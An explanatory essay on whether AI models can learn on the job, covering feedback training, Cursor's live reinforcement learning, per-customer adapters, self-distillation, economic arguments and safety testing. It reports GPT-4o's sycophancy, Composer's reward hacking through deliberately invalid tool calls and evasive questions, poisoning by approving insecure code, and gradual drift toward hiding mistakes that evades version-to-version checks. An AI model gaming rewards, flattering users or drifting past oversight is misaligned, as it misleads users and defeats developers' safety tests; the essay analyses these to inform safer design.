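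Most of the improvement came from copying a better model. Using the complaints helped on the short questions, but on the harder WildBench requests it worked less well than ignoring them. With data from LMSYS-Chat-1M, the complaints did not help Mistral even on the short questions. Liu and colleagues suggest that users in WildBench already state clearly what they want, and that a model trained to guess at unstated wishes may follow clear instructions less closely.

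Don-Yehiya and colleagues replied in September 2026 that the feedback is more useful than this suggests, and that AI judges fail to detect its usefulness. They put errors into good answers and had models revise them with and without feedback describing the error. Gemini 3 Flash fixed 95.6% of the errors with feedback and 86.3% without it. The much smaller Qwen3-8B fixed 77.9% with feedback and 42.7% without it. On real complaints, the rates were 89% and 70% for Gemini, and 53% and 26% for Qwen.

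Among real complaints where only the revision written with feedback had solved the problem, a strong AI judge preferred that revision just 34% of the time for Gemini and 54% for Qwen. A provider that uses such a judge to decide whether feedback is worth training on could therefore throw away useful corrections. The figures for real complaints are less certain than the others, because human checkers agreed only weakly with the automatic verdicts on whether a problem was solved.

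The reply makes a good case that complaints contain information, but it tested revised answers, not trained models. A model that fixes one answer when the complaint is in its prompt is learning in context. Liu and colleagues tested whether training on complaints improves a model's answers to other people's requests, which is harder to achieve with the same complaint.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

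User ratings can also change a model in ways nobody intended. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI started to withdraw it three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and helpful. The update added a signal from ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but the company's early assessment was that the new signal, changes to memory and fresher data had together weakened the main reward signal, which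 had been limiting sycophancy.

The usual checks did not stop the release. The automatic tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and released the update based on the positive results. A model that has learned to please users will tend to do well in a trial based on what users like, so such a trial provides little protection against this kind of error. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

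This update included several changes, so it is unclear how much of the problem came from the ratings. Still, the case shows that a company with a large testing operation can misread feedback from a great many people. A system that retrained itself on one person's reactions would have less data and probably no expert testers, and it could easily learn that the person is happier when it agrees with them.

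### A new version every five hours

Providers do learn from their users in aggregate, and the fastest published cycle is Cursor's. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, a March 2026 post by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company retrains Composer, its own coding model, on live use. The method is reinforcement learning (RL), which makes actions that earn a higher reward more likely. Cursor collects billions of tokens from sessions with the current version, converts users' reactions into rewards and updates all the weights. It then tests the new version and releases it if nothing has become significantly worse. The cycle takes about five hours.

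In a trial that compared versions of Composer 1.5 on live users, the share of the agent's edits that stayed in the codebase rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response times fell by 10.3%. The post reporting the trial gives no margins of error. These improvements are small, but they come from programmers' real work, and a company that can repeat the process several times a day may be able to accumulate them.

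Composer also found ways to earn rewards without doing better work. Cursor at first discarded any example with an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided the negative reward. Later, it learned to avoid risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. Cursor noticed that the model was editing less and changed the reward. A company can spot a trend like this across its whole user base, but in one customer's private model, more clarifying questions might just look like caution.

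None of this tailors the agent to the programmer's own corrections. Jackson and colleagues say the signal is noisy and they need large batches to see progress, so her correction is a tiny part of each update. Other customers may also want the opposite. Suppose 30 teams tell their agents to reset the test database and 70 tell theirs to keep the data. Unless the context shows which kind of team is asking, the pooled update makes resets less likely for everyone, including the 30 teams that asked for them. Pooling preserves the preferences most users share, such as a dislike of broken code. In March, Cursor was only exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations.

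### Separate weights for each customer

Giving each customer a separate model would avoid these conflicts, but it would be expensive. A model with a trillion weights takes up about a terabyte if each weight needs one byte, so 10,000 customers would need about 10,000 terabytes of storage. Idle chips would be a larger expense. A provider normally keeps its chips busy by running many customers' requests through the same copy of the model at once. The chips holding a private copy would sit idle whenever the customer stopped working, unless the provider unloaded the copy and loaded it again from storage when the customer came back.

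Adapters make this much cheaper. The most common kind, called LoRA (low-rank adaptation), leaves a weight matrix *W* unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices:

*W* + *BA*.

If *W* has 2,048 rows and 2,048 columns, it contains about 4.2 million numbers. If *B* has 32 columns and *A* has 32 rows, together they contain about 131,000, or 3% as many. That percentage shrinks as *W* grows, and would be less than 1% if *W* had 8,192 rows and columns. All customers can share *W*, and the provider loads only the *B* and *A* that differ between them. Transformer compares an adapter's size to that of a short iPhone video.

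Transformer says that adapters work for small updates but can't handle larger changes in skill. They also don't prevent forgetting while they are switched on, as the 71% drop measured by Lin and colleagues shows. But the provider can undo the damage by removing the adapter, which restores the original model.

Separate weights also reduce the privacy problem. The programmer's corrections may mention customers, unreleased products or passwords, and a model can reproduce text from its training data. Liu and colleagues list privacy leakage among the concerns about training on people's conversations. If her corrections went into weights that everyone shares, a stranger might extract some of them. With a private adapter, only people at her firm could, though some of them may not be allowed to see everything it learned from, such as payroll files. Saved notes, the usual alternative, are easier to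 control because someone can find a password in them and delete it, which is hard to do with weights.

Someone could also deliberately poison a model by feeding it false or harmful lessons. Transformer warns that if a model updated on every piece of feedback, bad actors could easily make it racist. Real conversations already contain a mild form of this. Liu and colleagues found users praising a model for answering requests it should have refused, so a system trained on praise would learn to comply with such requests more often. An attacker could more subtly corrupt a coding agent by repeatedly approving code with the same security hole. Private adapters would confine the damage to one customer, but one careless or hostile employee could still affect all of that customer's staff.

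The provider also has to retest a model after changing it. Cursor can do this because each cycle produces one new version. If 10,000 customers each had an adapter that changed daily, the provider would need 10,000 test runs a day. It could automate much of that, but OpenAI's experience suggests that automatic tests miss changes in how a model treats people, and experts can't try every customer's version. Customers would probably have to do part of the testing.

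### Training a model on what it does with a hint

A correction in the context can change an agent's behaviour at once. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) uses this effect to train the weights. The same model acts as both teacher and student. The teacher receives a question and an expert's example answer, while the student receives only the question. The student writes an answer, and training moves its probabilities for each token towards the teacher's.

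Let *x* be the question, *c* the example, *y* a possible answer and π the model's probabilities. Training reduces the divergence

*D* = Σ π(*y* | *x*) × log [π(*y* | *x*) / π(*y* | *x*, *c*)],

where the sum runs over all possible answers. Suppose that, without a reminder, the programmer's agent resets the database first with a probability of 10% and runs the migration straight away with a probability of 90%. With her correction in the context, these probabilities are reversed. *D* is then about 1.76, and it falls to 0 when the agent behaves the same way without the correction as with it. (In practice, Shenfeld and colleagues got the best results when they weighted the sum by the teacher's probabilities.)

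Ordinary fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce the expert's own words, which may be very unlike anything it would write. Here, the student trains on its own answers, and its teacher is the same model with an expert's example in its context, so the weights don't have to move as far. On a tool-use task, the teacher diverged from the original model by 0.68, compared with 1.26 for a model fine-tuned in the ordinary way. Qwen2.5-7B solved 42% of the task's examples unaided and all of them when acting as the teacher.

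The researchers then trained one model on tool use, science questions and medical questions in turn. With self-distillation, it improved at each new task and kept its earlier skills, but with ordinary fine-tuning it started to lose each skill when training moved on to the next.

They also taught the model about natural disasters that happened in 2025, after its original training data ended. Some test questions asked about the facts directly. Others were indirect, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid that year:

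| Method | Direct questions, every detail right | Indirect questions |
|---|---|---|
| Further training on the articles as plain text | 9% | 7% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on questions and answers | 80% | 80% |
| Self-distillation | 89% | 98% |
| No training, with the right article in the context | 91% | 100% |

The indirect questions matter most for a correction, because the programmer wants her agent to act on a rule, not just repeat it. But the model did best when it could read the right article, so for plain facts the main benefit of training is that nobody has to find the article first.

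Self-distillation needed about 2.5 times as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning and took about four times as long. Its results depend on how well the model uses the information in its context. The method did worse than ordinary fine-tuning on a model with 3 billion weights, but 4 points better on one with 7 billion and 7 points better on one with 14 billion. If that trend continues, the method should suit frontier models well. But an agent that ignores a rule in its context would be a poor teacher of that rule.

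The experiments differ most from everyday use in their expert examples, because a user's correction usually comes without a worked answer. When the teacher for the disaster questions saw only the article and no worked answer, accuracy on the direct questions fell from 89% to 75%. Even with good examples, the model still lost some earlier abilities. Shenfeld and colleagues leave learning from user conversations to future work.

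Cursor used a similar method to train Composer 2.5. When the agent called a tool that wasn't available, the teacher saw a short hint at that point in the session listing the tools that were. Training then moved the student's probabilities for that one step towards the teacher's. This is a good way to pick out which behaviour to change, and it shows that the method can work on a large commercial model. But Cursor built the hints itself and trained one model for all users. It also doesn't report how much of the new version's improvement came from the hints.

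### Changing only a few weights

Lin and colleagues tried to reduce the overlap between the weights that different lessons use. If two lessons use different weights, learning one can't overwrite the other. They replaced one layer in the middle of their model with a memory layer, a table of a million slots, of which the model looks up only 128 for each token. Training can then change the slots that matter for a new fact and freeze everything else.

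Some slots help with grammar or general knowledge and come up all the time, so changing them would damage unrelated abilities. To find the others, the researchers borrowed a formula that search engines use to pick out the distinctive words in a document. Each slot gets the score

(share of the current batch's lookups that use the slot) × log [(*N* + 1) / (*n* + 1)],

where *N* is a number of batches of ordinary training text, here 1,000, and *n* is the number of those batches that use the slot. Suppose a slot accounts for 1% of the lookups for a fact about a swimmer and appears in 9 of the 1,000 ordinary batches. Its score is 0.01 × log(1001/10), or about 0.046. A grammar slot that accounts for 2% of the lookups but appears in every ordinary batch scores 0, because log(1001/1001) is 0. Training changes only the slots with the highest scores, 500 of them in the experiment on single facts.

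The model learned the 1,000 trivia facts at least as well as with the other methods, and its score on the separate questions fell by 11%, compared with 89% and 71% for the others. The facts needed very little space. Changing 25 slots was enough for the model to learn how long the swimmer Michelle Smith-de Bruin was banned after a drugs test.

The new method does have an advantage, but the gap between 71% and 11% somewhat overstates it, because the two methods used different optimisers (the procedure that turns errors into weight changes). When Lin and colleagues gave the adapter the simpler optimiser used for sparse training, its score on the separate questions fell by only about a third, from 0.14 to 0.09. The adapter also learned less, scoring 0.58 on the new facts, while sparse training scored above 0.7.

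The model also had its memory layer from the start of its training, which commercial models generally would not. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) partly addresses this by adding memory layers to already trained models. In its tests, sparse training again let the model learn quickly with little forgetting, while ordinary fine-tuning taught it little and made it much worse at mathematics.

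Both studies mostly taught the models facts, which a search through stored documents can also supply. Lin and colleagues want agents to get better at coding through mistakes and feedback, but say their method still needs testing on larger models and harder tasks. Sparse training also doesn't settle how widely a correction should apply. It can protect a model's knowledge of French history while the model learns to reset databases. But migrations on a test database and on a live one probably use many of the same slots, so the mistake in the two-weight example could still happen.

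### Private weights as a product

By late 2026, some companies were selling ways to train a model on one customer's data. Thinking Machines Lab's *One Year of Tinker* (October 2026) describes a service that lets customers fine-tune models with a few lines of code. The lab thinks the market for custom models was small because the tools were poor, not because customers saw no value in them. Customers still have to supply the examples and decide what to reward, so the service does not provide an agent that learns whenever someone corrects it.

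Engram, a start-up, wants to automate more of this. Its co-founders are Jessy Lin, the first author of the sparse-memory study, and Dan Biderman, who earlier studied how much adapters learn and forget. In *Memory and Continual Learning*, a podcast interview by the investment firm Sequoia Capital, they describe training a separate adapter for each team on its documents, conversations and feedback. They are working with Notion, Microsoft and Harvey, which makes AI tools for lawyers. Biderman says that a trained model can answer some questions about a team using 100 tokens, while the best frontier models would use 100,000, because the trained model doesn't have to search and reread. This is a founder's claim about favourable examples. A comparison on new tasks with the same model, given well-kept notes instead of training, would be much stronger evidence. In the small experiment by Mirtaheri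 and colleagues, an adapter added little once the model already had past attempts in its context.

The large providers have mostly chosen notes over weight updates. In *A Startup Emerges From Stealth With Highly Personalized AI*, Hornstein reports that ChatGPT and Claude Code remember details and preferences this way, and that another start-up, First Person Labs, hopes to go further. Lin and Biderman think much of the reason is that the large companies want one model that is as capable as possible at everything, and treat memory more as a product feature. Engram also needs direct access to a model's weights, so it can work most easily with open models. A customer who prefers a closed model can have private weights only if the provider offers them.

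Whether to give customers their own adapters is a commercial choice. Adapters are small enough to serve, and Google already lets customers train them for Gemini. Providers could also afford the extra testing for a few large customers, though probably not for every individual subscriber. Forgetting is a technical problem, but it looks more manageable than it did in early 2025. Deciding how broadly to apply a single correction is harder, because better training methods don't supply the exceptions that the user left out. Preventing poisoning is partly the same problem, since it also requires deciding which lessons to apply more widely.

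A note is still better than training for a rule like the programmer's. Training is more useful for tacit familiarity, which Engram hopes to teach, but feedback is also vaguest there. Lin says in the interview that much of what happens at work is ambiguous, and that it can be hard to say what makes something good.

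## How much does the failure limit what AI systems can do?

People who agree that deployed models learn little on the job still disagree about how much it matters. Patel thinks this explains why models that do well on tests have had a limited effect on the economy. Some critics think notes and frequent new versions will make up for it, and others think models fail mostly for different reasons.

### The case against training skills in advance

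In his December 2025 essay, Patel notes that AI companies pay for simulated workplaces where a model practises skills such as using a web browser or building a financial model in Excel, and earns rewards for results that software can check. He argues that this spending makes sense only if models won't soon learn on the job. If they could, companies wouldn't need to train them in Excel beforehand, just as employers don't train new employees on every program they might use.

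Patel accepts that for common tools like browsers, teaching a skill once to every copy of a model is more efficient than having each customer teach it again, but he thinks most jobs depend on skills specific to one company. In his example, from a dinner conversation, a biologist said that part of her work was deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher answered that this was a textbook problem and they could easily train a model for it. Patel thinks it wouldn't be worth the trouble, because the next laboratory prepares its slides differently and every job contains many small tasks like this one.

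His argument depends on what a custom training run costs. Suppose it costs $5,000 and saves the biologist 20 minutes a week. If her time is worth $60 an hour, the laboratory needs almost five years to recover the money. Explaining the difference to a colleague takes a minute, which is a dollar of her time. But if an agent could set up the training by itself for $50, the laboratory would recover the money in less than three weeks.

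Patel also rejects the explanation that companies are just slow to adopt new technology. He cites AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, who notes that skilled immigrants fit into a new economy immediately and expects that an AI with the same abilities would too. The AI should be easier to take on than a person, since it could read a firm's messages and documents in minutes, and the firm could copy an AI worker that had already done the job well. Knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, and Patel estimated that AI companies' revenue at the time was about four orders of magnitude below what it would be if their models could do the same work.

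It is unclear how much of that gap comes from poor learning, because a model that made too many ordinary mistakes would also earn less than a person. Patel partly concedes this. He writes that if someone had shown him Gemini 3 in 2020, he would have been certain it could automate half of knowledge work. He expects that after real progress on continual learning, people will find that something else is missing too.

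### Can a frozen model imitate a learner?

Byrnes has a more technical reason to doubt that current methods will produce lasting learning. Language models get much of their ability by imitating people, since they are trained to predict text that people wrote. He asks whether a model trained this way could also imitate how people improve over many years.

Byrnes doubts that any practical network with frozen weights can reproduce the effect of a long series of weight updates, though he accepts that in-context learning can imitate a small number of them. For example, a program learning to play the video game Breakout might start by playing at random, with an update rule adjusting its weights until it plays well after a million steps. Researchers could train a second network to predict the program's moves over that whole period, then freeze the second network's weights. The second network may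 imitate the program well at any one stage, but to keep improving as the program does, it would have to reproduce the effect of all those updates without changing its own weights.

Byrnes also distinguishes information from knowledge. Notes can keep track of information, but a person who spends 20 years in a field gains new ways of thinking about it, and no set of notes would let a 15-year-old do the same work. In his most demanding example, a group of geniuses is sealed in a data centre for the equivalent of a hundred years. People would emerge with whole new sciences, but he thinks models with fixed weights would not, because they couldn't properly understand a truly unfamiliar field from a textbook in their context, let alone build on it.

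This argument applies only to models that learn by imitation and whose weights then stay fixed. It doesn't apply to a system that keeps training its weights on its own work. Byrnes doesn't conclude that language models are unintelligent or that they could never lead to superintelligence.

Most jobs also require much less than founding a science. Nearly everything the programmer's agent needs to know about her test database, her reviewer and her team's plans is information in Byrnes's sense. Her ability to see at a glance that a change is in the wrong place is closer to what he calls knowledge.

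AI models proved major theorems in 2026 without any lasting learning, so a frozen model can produce important new results. But mathematics suits such a model unusually well, because the problem is fully stated, a computer can check each step, and the model can write down every intermediate result exactly and reread it later. In biology, an observation such as a macrophage looking slightly abnormal is much harder to put into writing.

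### Longer contexts, better notes and new versions

Longer contexts alone seem unlikely to make up for a model's failure to learn from experience, though Dario Amodei has raised the possibility that they might be enough, even for what he calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Someone reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 working hours a year would cover 30 million words, or about 40 million tokens. That is 40 times the context limit of recent Claude models, so an agent with a year's experience would still have to choose what to keep.

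A more detailed version of this view combines long contexts with notes and frequent releases. Suppose a model has a million-token context and needs half of it for the current task. If it does ten tasks a day and adds 1,000 tokens of permanent notes for each, the other half fills up in 50 days. If it keeps the details in documents on disk and adds only 100 tokens per task, that half lasts 500 days. By then the provider has probably released a better model, which can take over the notes, shorten them and continue the work.

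Notes are easier to move to a new model than private weights are. A firm that trained an adapter for one model would probably have to train it again for the next, but any model can read a text file.

Developers could also train models to take better notes. After finishing a task, a model would write notes, and its reward would depend on how well a fresh copy did with them on later tasks. Some of those tasks would be unrelated to the first, so that the copy learned when to ignore a note. This could make agents better at acting on their saved lessons, which Zhao and colleagues found to be a weakness. It would help less with knowledge that nobody can put into words.

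Nathan Lambert, a language model researcher, objects that AI doesn't need to learn the way people do. That seems right for many tasks, because a model starts with far broader knowledge than any employee and can reread a project's main documents every morning.

Ryan Greenblatt went further in his reply to Patel's June 2025 essay, saying he expected AI to automate AI research before it could match the best people at learning on the job. He thought AI could make up for slow learning by using more data and computation and by building practice tasks for itself. He also thought every copy of a model would benefit from a single round of learning.

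He thought that AI systems that learned as efficiently as people would have enormous effects. He estimated that a human brain performs about 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime, and that the largest training runs would soon use 10²⁷, over 3,000 times as many. Such a system could therefore fit thousands of lifetimes of learning into one training run.

Patel finds it very implausible that an automated researcher without a child's basic ability to learn could discover how to build a human-like learner. An early result from Epoch AI gives his doubt some support. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe a test in which agents tried to invent a machine-learning method as good as one from a recent paper they had never seen. In the paper's method, a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. The agents achieved at most 15% of that method's improvement, despite using thousands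 of dollars' worth of computing time.

The comparison is demanding because it uses a paper that succeeded, and many human teams looking for a new method would also fall short. The result may not last long. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure.

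### Eleven tasks from Epoch AI's own work

Mathematics and machine learning are special cases. Epoch AI has tested models on more ordinary office work, using its own employees' tasks. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the October round, in which six models attempted 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model had its own workspace and Google account and about as much context as a new employee would get. It made one attempt at each task, without human help.

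In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best. Their work met 65% of the criteria on average, but on every task Epoch AI would have rejected it or sent it back for revision. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested those two successors and four other models on real Epoch tasks, and none met the standard for an employee.

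The October failures had several causes, and missing local knowledge explains only some of them:

| What happened | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra set a token budget too low in a pilot experiment, so 22% of runs gave no answer, and then treated this as a key finding about the models | Poor research judgement, since a careful outsider would have suspected the budget |
| Fable 5.1 made a cluttered chart, although it had many examples of Epoch's style | Failure to learn a local style from the examples in its context |
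| Models proposed promising research directions but struggled to design workable experiments | Mostly poor judgement, though knowing what colleagues had already tried might help |
| Open-weight models struggled even with well-defined tasks | Lack of general ability |

The first and last failures support Greenblatt's view that something other than learning is often the bottleneck. An agent with a perfect memory could still set the budget too low the first time, though it would be less likely to repeat the error once someone pointed it out.

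The chart supports Patel's argument. Fable already had the information a note would have supplied, but it couldn't work out from the examples what Epoch's designers leave out. The clean, simple chart used for comparison came from an Epoch designer, who presumably had practice in the house style.

A trial with one attempt per task measures how well a model does when it is new to the work. Epoch could measure how much poor learning limits the model by returning its graded work and giving it new tasks of the same kind the next week, both with and without its notes.

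A better model can make this sort of learning unnecessary for some tasks. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic charting task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

When a model falls slightly short on a repeated task, the time spent correcting it adds up. Suppose a designer spends half an hour each week correcting a chart made by an agent. If the agent keeps making the same mistakes, the corrections take 26 hours a year. If each week's corrections made the next week's 10% shorter, they would take about five hours. Poor learning therefore matters most for repeated work that a model can nearly do, and hardly at all for a task that someone needs only once.

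### Safety tests for a model that keeps learning

Learning from experience has large implications for safety as well as for the economy, as Epoch AI noted in *The Epoch Brief* (2026) when it launched its board-game test in July. Developers test a model before release, and the results stay useful only if the model remains much the same. That is a reasonable assumption when the weights are fixed, but a model that learned from its work could gain a dangerous skill months after passing the tests.

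Saved notes already weaken the assumption that a model won't become more capable after release. In the bank customer-service experiment by Tablan and colleagues, notes multiplied Mistral Large's success rate by about 2.7. Suppose a developer will release a model only if it succeeds at fewer than 20% of a set of dangerous tasks, such as breaking into computer networks. A new model that scores 12% would pass, but if notes improved its score by the same factor after release, it would reach about 32%, above the developer's limit.

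Hacking may be harder to learn from notes than a bank's policies are, but developers can test this by letting a model practise the dangerous tasks and keep notes before they measure its score. They should also try giving it notes from stronger models, which helped Mistral Large more than its own notes did.

A model's behavior could also drift. Suppose it updates every day and each update makes it half a percentage point more likely to hide a mistake from its user. A test that compares each version with the previous day's and detects only changes of two points or more would pass every update, even though the total change after 30 updates would be 15 points. Comparing each version with the original release would reveal the drift. When GPT-4o became too flattering, OpenAI had a single version to examine and withdraw. Examining and withdrawing thousands of private versions would be much harder.

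Models that retain what they learn could also be safer. An agent that deleted a customer's live database might not repeat the mistake if it retained the correction. If copies of a model could merge what each has learned, as Patel imagines, a correction at one firm could prevent the same accident at every other firm using the model.

Merging would spread bad lessons as widely as good ones, including lessons from users who object when a model refuses a dangerous request. A provider would probably have to prevent user corrections from changing some safety rules, and check other lessons before sharing them.

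Lessons are easier to check when they are in plain text. But a model trained to write the notes that most help its later copies might develop a dense shorthand that people can't follow. Greenblatt warned that a memory made of the model's internal numbers instead of words would greatly increase the risk of misalignment, in which an AI pursues aims its developers didn't intend. Providers may therefore have good reason to prefer readable notes, even if a less readable memory would make their agents learn faster.
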